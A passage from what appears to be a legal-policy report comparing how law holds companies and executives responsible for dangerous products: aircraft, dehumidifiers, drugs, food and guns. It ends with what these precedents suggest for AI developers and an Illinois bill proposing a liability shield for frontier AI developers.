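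Regulators had a more direct effect on the aircraft. They grounded the MAX worldwide until Boeing made MCAS less powerful and connected it to two sensors, according to Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024). While under investigation, Boeing also created a safety committee on its board and made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the business units. It is hard to tell how much of this reorganisation was due to the threat of prosecution.

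### Gree's dehumidifiers

The Gree case closely resembles the invented heater case. Gree USA sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent company, and some of them overheated and caught fire. According to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*, prosecutors said two executives, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, received several reports of the danger in September 2012. They kept selling the machines for at least six months before they told the Consumer Product Safety Commission, despite its 24-hour reporting rule. Recall notices later linked more than 450 fires to Gree's dehumidifiers.

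The companies settled first, in October 2021. Gree USA agreed to plead guilty to failing to report the defect, while its parent and a Hong Kong affiliate signed a deferred prosecution agreement. Together they agreed to pay $91 million. Prosecutors had never before used the Consumer Product Safety Act to criminally charge a company for failing to report.

In November 2023 a jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report the defect and of conspiring to defraud the commission. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh to 40 months and a $12,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for up to ten years, and the defence for probation. According to Courthouse News, the judge thought the men had put their own finances above consumer safety. Both were part-owners as well as managers, and in a court filing that Gree (2021) published, prosecutors described a small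 group of owner-executives who effectively controlled Gree USA. One defence lawyer complained of a two-tiered justice system, because the Chinese parent company was given a deal while the American executives were sent to prison.

Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both men appealed. Prosecutors have since used the same reporting law against Royal Sovereign International. In April 2026, a court fined the company $8 million after it admitted wilfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

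### Corporate homicide in Britain and France

British and French prosecutors can charge a company with homicide without showing that it lied to anyone. Britain passed its Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act in 2007, after large companies had escaped conviction for years. For example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, but the prosecution of its operator collapsed because no single senior person was guilty of manslaughter.

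The Act lets prosecutors rely instead on the failings of senior managers as a group. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the company encouraged those failings. Fines have no upper limit, but no individual can be guilty under the Act. It covers companies that supply goods, so a manufacturer could face a charge over a deadly design, but prosecutors have mostly used it against small and medium-sized companies after deaths at work. In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Act. It was fined £385,000 over the death of a young geologist in a trench collapse.

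France requires less fault than Britain to convict a company over a death. Ordinary negligence is enough for involuntary homicide, even if the company caused the death only indirectly. Since 2000, French law has required a more serious fault to convict individuals who cause a death indirectly, but not to convict companies.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the pilots' reaction put the aircraft into a stall. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent Airbus and Air France to trial. In 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies, finding some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

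On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted them. The judges held that each company's negligence had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way, and they rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots alone were to blame. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus:

- Its cockpit display did not explain the origin of the failure in the first few seconds.
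- It had not introduced a suitable procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident. Experts thought the crew could still have saved the plane at 35,000 feet.
- It rated the probe failure as "major" when a rating of "dangerous" would have led regulators to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines about earlier incidents, which delayed better training.

Air France trained its pilots poorly and failed to learn from its own crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009. The only design fault was in the display, and the judges' objection was that it left out information.

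Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates this to a few minutes of either company's revenue, and reports that analysts did not expect the ruling to change regulators' view of the crash. Pilot training and the use of airspeed sensors had changed after the accident, long before the verdict. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) notes that prosecutors at the first trial had not supported a conviction. In September 2026, a Paris court imposed the same maximum fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair for a 2014 crash in the Sahel, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

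### Is concealment easier to punish than design?

| Case | Main accusation | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1980 | Recklessly failing to repair or warn | Jury | Acquittal |
| Toyota, 2014, and GM, 2015 | Concealing defects | Settlement | $1.2 billion and $900 million; charges later dropped |
| Boeing, 2021–2025 | Deceiving a regulator | Settlements | Payments; charge dismissed |
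| Mark Forkner, 2022 | Deceiving a regulator and airlines | Jury | Acquittal |
| Gree executives, 2023 | Failing to report a defect | Jury | Prison, with appeals filed |
| Airbus and Air France, 2026 | Negligently causing deaths | Judges | Maximum fines, with further appeals announced |

American prosecutors have got far more from companies accused of concealment than from those accused of dangerous design, but nearly all of it came through settlements. Juries decided only two of the concealment cases, acquitting Forkner and convicting the Gree executives. The evidence that prosecutors lose on design is even weaker, because it rests mainly on Ford's acquittal, and the judge had already excluded the design decision from that case.

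There are still good reasons to expect concealment to be easier to prove. One is that failing to report a defect is a crime even if nobody gets hurt, so the Gree prosecutors did not have to show that the executives' silence caused any particular fire. Ford could dispute causation by pointing to the speed of the van, and Airbus could do so by pointing to the pilots' actions.

State of mind is also easier to prove in a concealment case. Every car design trades some safety against cost, weight and space, so jurors in a recklessness case must decide whether an engineering compromise was a gross departure from what other makers did. In a concealment case, prosecutors can compare what a company knew with what it told the regulator, but the comparison is persuasive only if they can prove what a particular defendant knew. Chu and Loh had received the reports themselves, whereas Forkner's lawyers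 could point to an out-of-date document.

American federal law also makes it easier for prosecutors to charge companies with deception than with selling a dangerous product. Bharara explained that prosecutors had no general offence of selling a deadly car, but they did have broad laws against fraud and deceiving regulators. Federal prosecutors took the same approach with the robotaxi company Cruise, which admitted in 2024 to filing a false report about a crash.

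Charges of this kind do not punish the original decision. Boeing could have relied on a single sensor without committing the crime it admitted, as long as it told every part of the FAA about that design. Such charges may also discourage companies from looking for defects, because executives cannot hide test results they never received. Unless the law required an AI developer to test for dangers and report them, the developer could often legally stay silent.

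## How does drug law hold companies and executives criminally responsible?

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gives American prosecutors a general offence of selling a dangerous product, which they lacked against General Motors. A company that ships contaminated food or a wrongly labelled drug commits a federal crime even if it hid nothing. A manager who had the authority to prevent the shipment can also be guilty.

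### From a bad shipment to a felony

The Act prohibits a list of acts and "the causing thereof". The main prohibited act is sending adulterated or misbranded food, drugs, medical devices or cosmetics across state lines.

Adulteration concerns the state of the product and how the company made or stored it. Food is adulterated if it contains anything filthy or decomposed, or if the company kept it in insanitary conditions where it may have become contaminated. The word "may" means that prosecutors need not prove contamination. A drug is adulterated if its strength or purity is wrong, or if its maker departed from good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself has no defects.

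A drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, or lacks adequate warnings or directions for use. If the heater in the invented case had been a drug, shipping it without a warning about the thermostat would have been a crime even if it never caused a fire.

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets two levels of punishment. A first violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. It is a strict liability crime, so prosecutors do not have to prove a guilty state of mind (mens rea). The Act limits the fine to $1,000, but a general sentencing law raises this to $100,000 for an individual if nobody died. The violation becomes a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, if the offender intended to defraud or mislead, or already had a conviction under the same provision. A repeat offender can be guilty of the felony without any intent. In *United States v. Marschall*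 (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld such a conviction and rejected Richard Marschall's argument that prosecutors had to prove he knew the drugs he shipped were misbranded.

### The manager's duty to prevent violations

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of adulterated drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it thought only the company was a "person" who could break this law.

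The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction in 1943 by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that companies in an illicit trade would treat fines as a licence fee if nobody inside them could be guilty. He admitted that the rule could be hard on people who were unaware of any wrongdoing, but wrote that they at least had a chance to find out about the danger, while the public was "wholly helpless". Anyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment was guilty, but he refused to define who that was and left it to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. The dissenters answered that guilt is personal. They also noted that the Senate had passed a clause punishing company officers in an earlier food and drug bill, but that the 1906 Act omitted it.

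The U.S. Supreme Court gave the responsible corporate officer doctrine its present form in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found mouse droppings and gnawed packages in the Baltimore warehouse. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. Inspectors returned in March and found that conditions had improved but rodents were still contaminating food.

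Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". He conceded that mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The justices upheld the verdict. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he took part in the violation or knew about it. His title alone was not enough, but jurors could consider the company by-law that gave him "general and active supervision" of its business. The duty is mainly to set up measures that prevent violations, and secondarily to find and fix those that occur.

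An officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, since the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. The justices accepted that a company president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 shops, but this did not mean he was unable to deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. The 1970 letter weakened Park's defence because it had put him on notice that delegation was not working.

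Justice Potter Stewart read the majority as requiring negligence and agreed with that standard, but he dissented because the trial judge had never explained it to the jurors. In his view, the judge had told them only to convict Park if they found him accountable, which gave them no standard to apply. The difference between negligence and strict liability may have seemed to matter little in practice, since the fine totaled $250.

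### Three months in prison for the egg executives

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Tests of the hens and barns had been positive increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents, and manure piled to the rafters near one henhouse. Employees had bribed a federal inspector and falsified safety records.

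The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours, as responsible corporate officers, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

They appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for what others did. Judge Diana Murphy (2016) rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*, writing for the majority of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest. She reasoned that the two men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation. Jack had decided which barns to test, Peter had coordinated much of the rodent control, and neither claimed to have been powerless. The trial judge had reasonably found that they "knew or should have known" of the risks. Murphy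 also considered three months a fairly light penalty and noted that a misdemeanour conviction did not make them felons.

Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result, but only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. He thought that under *Park*, an officer can be convicted for a subordinate's violation only if the officer was negligent.

Judge Clarence Beam dissented, finding no precedent for jailing someone without a guilty mind. Neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. Beam considered one earlier prison sentence, from 1943, out of date, and in another case the executive had personally taken part in the decisions. The government had conceded that nobody at Quality Egg knew the eggs were contaminated. The company had no legal duty to follow the new salmonella rules until July 2010, and it recalled hundreds of millions of eggs as soon as the FDA alerted it.

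The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Since Judges Gruender and Beam both had serious doubts about prison without personal fault, a prosecutor who wants a prison term would be wise to prove negligence, even though the Act does not mention it.

### Purdue's two guilty pleas

OxyContin is a slow-release opioid painkiller that Purdue began selling in 1996. Purdue's sales representatives told doctors that it was less addictive and harder to abuse than other painkillers, although the company's own study showed that abusers could extract most of the opioid from a tablet. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to the felony of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives, Michael Friedman, Howard Udell and Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors did not accuse them of knowing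 about the false claims.

The company paid $600 million. This was 90% of its profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence, according to Brownlee (2007) in *Ensuring That Death and Serious Injury Are More Than a Business Cost*. The company would have earned some of that profit through honest marketing. Even so, a sanction smaller than the profit is a weak deterrent for any company that thinks it might escape detection.

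The three executives paid $34.5 million in total, and each received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. Judge James Jones called the question of prison "a close one" in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al*, but decided against it because the government had not proved that the executives knew of the wrongdoing. John Brownlee, the chief federal prosecutor in western Virginia, told senators that prison for a first strict liability offence would have been unusual. The New York Times reported in 2018 that prosecutors on the case had recommended felony charges against all three men, but that senior officials in Washington had not supported the charges.

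The health department's inspector general, HHS-OIG, also excluded the executives from federal health programmes, which cut them off from much of their industry. An administrative judge upheld a 15-year exclusion in 2009, and an appeals board reduced it to 12 years. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could exclude them but had not justified the length of the exclusion.

Prosecutors did not have to prove that Purdue's misbranding had harmed anyone, because the crime was complete once the company shipped a misbranded drug. Compensation was harder to establish. Purdue contended that any insurer seeking it would have to trace each payment to a particular doctor who had believed a particular false statement and would otherwise have prescribed something else. Civil courts had repeatedly ruled that injured users could not prove that the misbranding caused their injuries. Judge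 Jones refused to add further compensation to the plea deal because proving causation could take years.

Purdue Pharma, an affiliate of Purdue Frederick, kept selling OxyContin under a five-year compliance agreement with the health department. Corporate Crime Reporter asked the company why Purdue Frederick had pleaded guilty instead of Purdue Pharma, but got no answer. A likely reason is that a conviction would have shut Purdue Pharma out of federal health programmes, which pay for a large share of American prescriptions.

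Brownlee predicted that the convictions would be a strong warning to executives at other drug companies, but they did not stop Purdue, which pleaded guilty to three felony conspiracies in November 2020. The Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates the conduct from 2007 to 2017, so some of it took place under the compliance agreement. Purdue had marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect of supplying people with no medical need. It had also paid kickbacks to doctors and misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep the pills off the black market.

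On 28 April 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue to a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture, but the company was bankrupt. The government agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture for money going to states, local governments and tribes. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal*, reports that the government will collect just $225 million. Prosecutors charged no employees or owners. Arleo said she had sent street dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence".

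Much more money is coming through the bankruptcy court. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue and have denied wrongdoing, received about $10.7 billion from it between 2008 and 2018, and say that nearly half went to taxes for the business. They will contribute up to $7 billion over 15 years to a $7.4 billion settlement. In return, everyone who accepts the settlement gives up the right to sue them over opioids. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier version in 2024 because it also protected the family from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it.

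Individual victims will share $865 million, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal*. Most can expect between $8,000 and $16,000, and people who cannot find old prescription records may get nothing. A new company, Knoa Pharma (2026), has replaced Purdue and appointed a chief executive in July. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a bankruptcy judge refused in October to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which will help fund the settlement.

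### Insys and McKinsey

Prosecutors sent more executives to prison at Insys, where they could prove intent. Insys made a fentanyl spray for cancer patients with severe pain. It paid doctors to prescribe the spray, largely through sham speaking fees, and misled insurers about patients' diagnoses to get it covered. In May 2019 a Boston jury convicted the founder, John Kapoor, and four colleagues of racketeering conspiracy. The former chief executive and the former head of sales had pleaded guilty and testified against them.

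Kapoor received five and a half years in prison, and the other six executives received between a year and 33 months. The trial judge had thrown out part of the verdict, finding too little evidence that the defendants intended doctors to prescribe the spray to people who did not need it, but an appeals court restored it in 2021. Insys agreed to pay $225 million and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty. Insys filed for bankruptcy within days of the settlement.

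McKinsey, a consulting firm that never made an opioid, advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales. Prosecutors charged the firm with conspiring with Purdue to misbrand a controlled drug and with obstructing justice. In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Martin Elling, a former senior partner, pleaded guilty to destroying records and received six months in prison. Prosecutors charged no individuals over the advice itself.

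| Defendant | Did the crime require knowledge or intent? | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| John Park | No | $250 fine |
| Purdue executives, 2007 | No | Probation; $34.5 million between them |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster | No | Three months in prison and $100,000 each |
| John Kapoor, Insys | Yes | Five and a half years in prison |
| Martin Elling, McKinsey | Yes | Six months in prison |

Long prison terms in the drug industry have come from convictions for ordinary crimes such as fraud and drug dealing. Law360's *2 Ex-Telehealth Execs Sentenced For $100M Adderall Scheme* describes a case in which the founder of an online health company received six years for illegally distributing a stimulant. The officer doctrine lets prosecutors convict managers without proving that they knew of the violation, but judges have been reluctant to punish those managers severely.

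### A manslaughter conviction over Mediator

Unlike the American drug companies, the French drug maker Servier faced a homicide charge. The charge concerned Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' heart valves. Doctors widely prescribed it for weight loss, and it stayed on the French market until 2009.

In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and of involuntary homicide and injury. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the court fined the company €2.7 million and gave Jean-Philippe Seta, formerly its second-in-command, a suspended four-year prison sentence. Prosecutors had asked for a fine of €10.3 million. The court also found France's drug regulator guilty of involuntary homicide and injury and fined it €303,000, according to the newspaper.

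In December 2023, an appeal court also convicted Servier of fraud. Reuters' *French drugmaker Servier ordered to pay $471 million for Mediator scandal* reports that the judges found Servier had sold the drug knowing it was potentially harmful. They ordered the company to repay €415.6 million to the social security system and raised the criminal fines to almost €9 million, but declined to confiscate its profits from the drug. Servier announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation.

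A criminal court can hold a company responsible for deaths even when many people who blame the same drug cannot link it to their own illness. According to Servier (2026), judges or court experts had examined 993 civil claims by 30 June 2026 and attributed only 263 to Mediator.

### Would the drug model work for AI?

Drug prosecutions rely on licensing, a defined duty, a named person with authority, and records. AI developers work under only some of these conditions.

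The FDA approves each drug for particular uses and with an agreed label, so prosecutors can compare a company's sales claims with that label. American law does not require a licence to release an AI model, and a general-purpose model has no list of approved uses. But the officer doctrine can work without product licences, since nobody had to approve the food in Acme's warehouse or the DeCosters' eggs before sale. Approval can also help a company justify false claims. OxyContin's package insert stated that its slow absorption was "believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug, and Purdue's sales representatives based false claims on that sentence.

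A defined duty matters more, and a rule against "adulterated" AI models would be hard to write. An inspector can see whether mice have got into a warehouse, but no accepted test shows that a model is unfit for release. The rule against misbranding would be easier to adapt, because investigators can compare what a developer says about its safety tests with the results. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, but its penalties are civil and fall on the company.

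AI developers have executives who decide whether to release a model, so a law could easily require each company to name one. That executive could sometimes argue convincingly that they were powerless to prevent a violation. Nobody can yet guarantee how a large model will respond to every request, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. The Supreme Court's decision in United States v. Park suggests that a court would look at what the executive did control, such as whether to delay the release or to shut down a model running on the company's own servers after a warning.

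The FDA can legally inspect factories and warehouses, and drug makers must keep records of each batch. At Quality Egg, inspectors found almost no barn records showing that staff had followed the written safety plans, which became evidence against the company. AI developers can log what their systems do in far more detail than a farmer can, but in the United States they mostly decide what to keep, and no federal inspector has a general right to see it. Even with subpoenas, Brownlee's office needed about five years, nearly 300 interviews and several million documents to build the first Purdue case. Regular inspections would also produce warnings like the letter Park received in 1970. Without such warnings, an AI executive could more easily argue that nobody had told them their safety system was failing.

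## Why are gun makers protected from lawsuits, and should AI developers be?

Drug companies are held responsible for false labels and dirty factories, but a criminal can kill someone with a gun that is well made and correctly labelled. Gun makers are therefore the closest comparison for an AI developer whose model works as intended and helps a user hurt somebody. In 2005 Congress gave the gun industry a liability shield, a law that bars or limits claims against an industry. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has supported a shield for AI developers.

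### The city lawsuits

New Orleans sued gun makers in October 1998, and Chicago followed in November. More than 30 cities and counties eventually brought similar cases, mostly to recover what gun violence cost them in policing and medical care. New Orleans argued that guns were defective if they had no lock or other device to stop unauthorised people from firing them. Chicago relied on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers a whole community. Undercover Chicago police had posed as gang members in suburban gun shops, and staff sold them guns anyway. Chicago accused the makers of oversupplying those shops while knowing the guns would end up in the city.

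The cities lost most of these cases. Louisiana's legislature passed a law to stop the New Orleans suit, and the Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's in 2004, partly because too many decisions by other people came between the makers and the shootings. But a few companies made concessions. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson promised the federal government that it would fit locks and supervise its dealers, and some cities agreed to drop it from their suits. Gun owners boycotted the company and its sales fell. In 2004 the rifle maker Bushmaster paid $550,000 to victims of two snipers in the Washington area.

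Supporters of protecting gun makers from lawsuits argued that the suits were baseless and could ruin a company even if it won. Opponents could answer that judges were already dismissing the weak ones.

### What the 2005 Act bars

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars civil and administrative cases over harm that results from someone's "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition. It protects makers, importers and dealers, and it applies to cities as well as to injured people. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for lawyers who sue the industry, explains that judges first ask whether a case fits this description, which most do, and then whether one of six exceptions saves it. According to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, a case can go ahead if:

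- a court has convicted the defendant of transferring a gun knowing that someone would use it in a violent crime;
- a seller gave a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it (negligent entrustment), or was negligent because it broke a safety law (negligence per se);
- a maker or seller knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm;
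- the defendant broke a contract or warranty connected with the purchase;
- a defect in design or manufacture caused the injury while someone was using the gun in an intended or foreseeable way;
- the U.S. attorney general is enforcing federal gun laws.

The exception for defects does not apply when someone fires the gun through a deliberate act that is also a crime, because the Act treats that act as the only proximate cause. In 2001 a 13-year-old Illinois boy took the magazine out of his father's pistol, thought this had unloaded it, and shot and killed his friend Joshua Adames. The Adames family argued that a safer pistol would not have fired without the magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the Act barred their claim, because the boy had meant to pull the trigger and doing so was an offence.

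Claims against gun shops have done better. In 2012 a Missouri mother called a shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it. The state's supreme court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment. According to Everytown Law, a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict in January 2026 against Walmart, which had sold a gun to an employee despite obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication.

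The Act does not restrict criminal prosecutions, so prosecutors can still charge a gun maker if they can prove it committed a crime.

### Sandy Hook and the marketing of a rifle

Most attempts to sue manufacturers rely on the exception for knowing violations of sales and marketing laws. Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the plaintiff must identify another law that the company broke. The main dispute has been whether that law has to be about guns. Giffords notes that two federal appeals courts rejected claims under general public nuisance laws, while state appeals courts in Connecticut, Indiana and New York allowed claims under general laws on nuisance or unfair business practices.

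The Connecticut case, *Soto v. Bushmaster*, followed the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. The killer's mother had bought the Bushmaster rifle legally, and it worked as designed. Nine families sued under Connecticut's general law against unfair trade practices. They argued that Bushmaster's owner, Remington, had promoted the use of a military-style weapon to attack people, with slogans such as "Consider your man card reissued".

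In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed this claim by four votes to three. It rejected the families' broader argument that selling such a rifle to any civilian was negligent entrustment. Remington went bankrupt, and its insurers agreed in February 2022 to pay $73 million. Because the case settled, the families never had to prove to a jury that the killer had seen the advertisements or been influenced by them.

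### Why Mexico lost

Mexico tried to use the same exception against American gun makers in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. It alleged that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Act's two examples of qualifying violations are falsifying or omitting legally required records and helping someone sell a gun to a buyer who cannot legally have one. Mexico accused the makers of helping with such sales, so it had to show that they had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes.

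On 5 June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the suit by nine votes to none. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers broke the law and that the makers knew it. But an accomplice must intend to help a crime succeed, and she gave several reasons why Mexico's allegations fell short of this:

- Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted. It therefore had to show that they helped illegal sales in a deliberate and systematic way.
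- The makers mostly sold to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers. Mexico did not plausibly allege that the makers treated criminal dealers differently from honest ones.
- Failing to stop dealers from making bulk sales was an omission. Kagan wrote that a company does not become the accomplice of independent shops merely by failing to police them, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).
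- Military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names might appeal to cartels, but many law-abiding people also bought them.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that the justices did not decide whether the gun makers were a proximate cause of the violence. The intent requirement in that case would also matter if an AI company were sued over a user's crime.

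Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson instead saw the main flaw as Mexico's failure to allege that the makers themselves had broken any specific law, Howe reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit*. She wrote that Mexico was complaining about practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit".

### States write new duties

In 2021 New York required gun companies to use reasonable safeguards against trafficking, theft and straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for someone else who often could not legally buy it. Giffords lists ten more states with similar laws, most recently Virginia, whose law took effect in July 2026. In many of these states, both injured people and state officials can sue.

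Under these laws, a plaintiff does not have to show what Mexico failed to show, that the gun maker wanted its dealers' crimes to succeed. Under the general accomplice rule, a maker that ignores what its dealers do has only failed to act. If a state requires reasonable controls, that failure can itself be the violation. The maker must still have committed the violation knowingly, and the violation must be a proximate cause of the harm.

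The industry argued that the 2005 Act overrides New York's law, but a federal appeals court in Manhattan disagreed in July 2025. According to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law* (2025), Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the outcome but called New York's law "a broad public nuisance statute" and left room for narrower challenges. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal on 15 June 2026, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James*. Since the challengers sued before anyone had enforced the law against them, a gun company can still argue that the Act bars a particular suit. The Supreme Court's refusal also sets no precedent for other states.

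By contrast, Giffords counts 32 states that give gun companies extra immunity or stop local governments from suing at least some of them.

### The industry's case and the victims' case

Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, defends the Act as a way "to prevent baseless litigation from bankrupting an entire industry". Smith & Wesson's lawyer, Noel Francisco, told the ABA Journal that his client makes a "legal, constitutionally protected product" and is not responsible when criminals misuse it. A manufacturer never meets the buyer, and a licensed dealer has to run the background check. The industry also objects to lawsuits that would impose rules legislators had refused to pass. Smith & Wesson showed how this could happen in 2000, when it agreed to new restrictions under pressure from lawsuits.

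Victims' lawyers answer that they want to sue companies for their own carelessness and that the criminal can be punished as well. Everytown Law cites data suggesting that a small share of dealers sells most of the guns that police recover at crime scenes, so a maker could cut off those dealers without much effect on honest customers. Giffords argues that immunity gives careless companies an advantage over rivals that pay for precautions. (How far immunity actually changes safety is a separate, empirical question.)

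Immunity can also leave victims worse off than if they had never sued. After a gunman killed their daughter in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, two parents sued the companies that had sold him ammunition, magazines and body armour online. They wanted the companies to vet buyers better and did not ask for money. A Colorado law, since repealed, made them pay the companies more than $200,000 in legal costs, and they went bankrupt and lost their home.

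The industry's argument is strongest when several sales separate the manufacturer from the shooter. It is much weaker when a company had a specific warning, as the Missouri shop did. The Act's negligent entrustment exception reflects this difference for sellers.

### Prosecuting the person who supplied the gun

Prosecutors have used specific warnings in the same way, charging parents who gave a gun to a child but not the companies that made the guns.

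In November 2021 James Crumbley bought a pistol for his 15-year-old son, Ethan. Four days later, teachers at Oxford High School in Michigan found a drawing of a gun on Ethan's schoolwork with the words "The thoughts won't stop. Help me." The school called in James and his wife, Jennifer. They did not mention the pistol or take their son home, and Ethan shot four students dead that day. In 2024 separate juries convicted the parents of involuntary manslaughter, and a judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison.

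Colin Gray gave his son, Colt, a rifle for Christmas in 2023, a few months after sheriff's deputies questioned them both about online threats to attack a school. In September 2024 Colt, then 14, allegedly used it to kill two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in Georgia. In March 2026 a jury convicted Colin Gray of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter.

None of these parents wanted a shooting, so prosecutors could not have convicted them as accomplices. Prosecutors instead charged them for their own recklessness or negligence, and the jurors did not accept that a son's decision to kill relieved his parents of responsibility.

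An AI developer can resemble either the gun maker or the parent. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has little more control over it than Smith & Wesson has over a pistol in Mexico, but one that runs a chatbot on its own servers deals directly with each user and can record conversations and close accounts. If its staff had read a user's plans for an attack and kept serving that user, the developer would look more like the Crumbleys.

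### The Illinois bill

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed the most explicit proposal to protect AI developers. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), covered developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Under the bill, a developer that met certain conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

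The bill defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person had done it. The bill therefore covered rogue AI agents as well as misuse by criminals, whereas the gun law requires a human wrongdoer.

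To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it until it released the model. It also had to publish a summary of its test results at release. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. It could skip both conditions if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in its abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, though the bill did not require a model to pass the evaluation.

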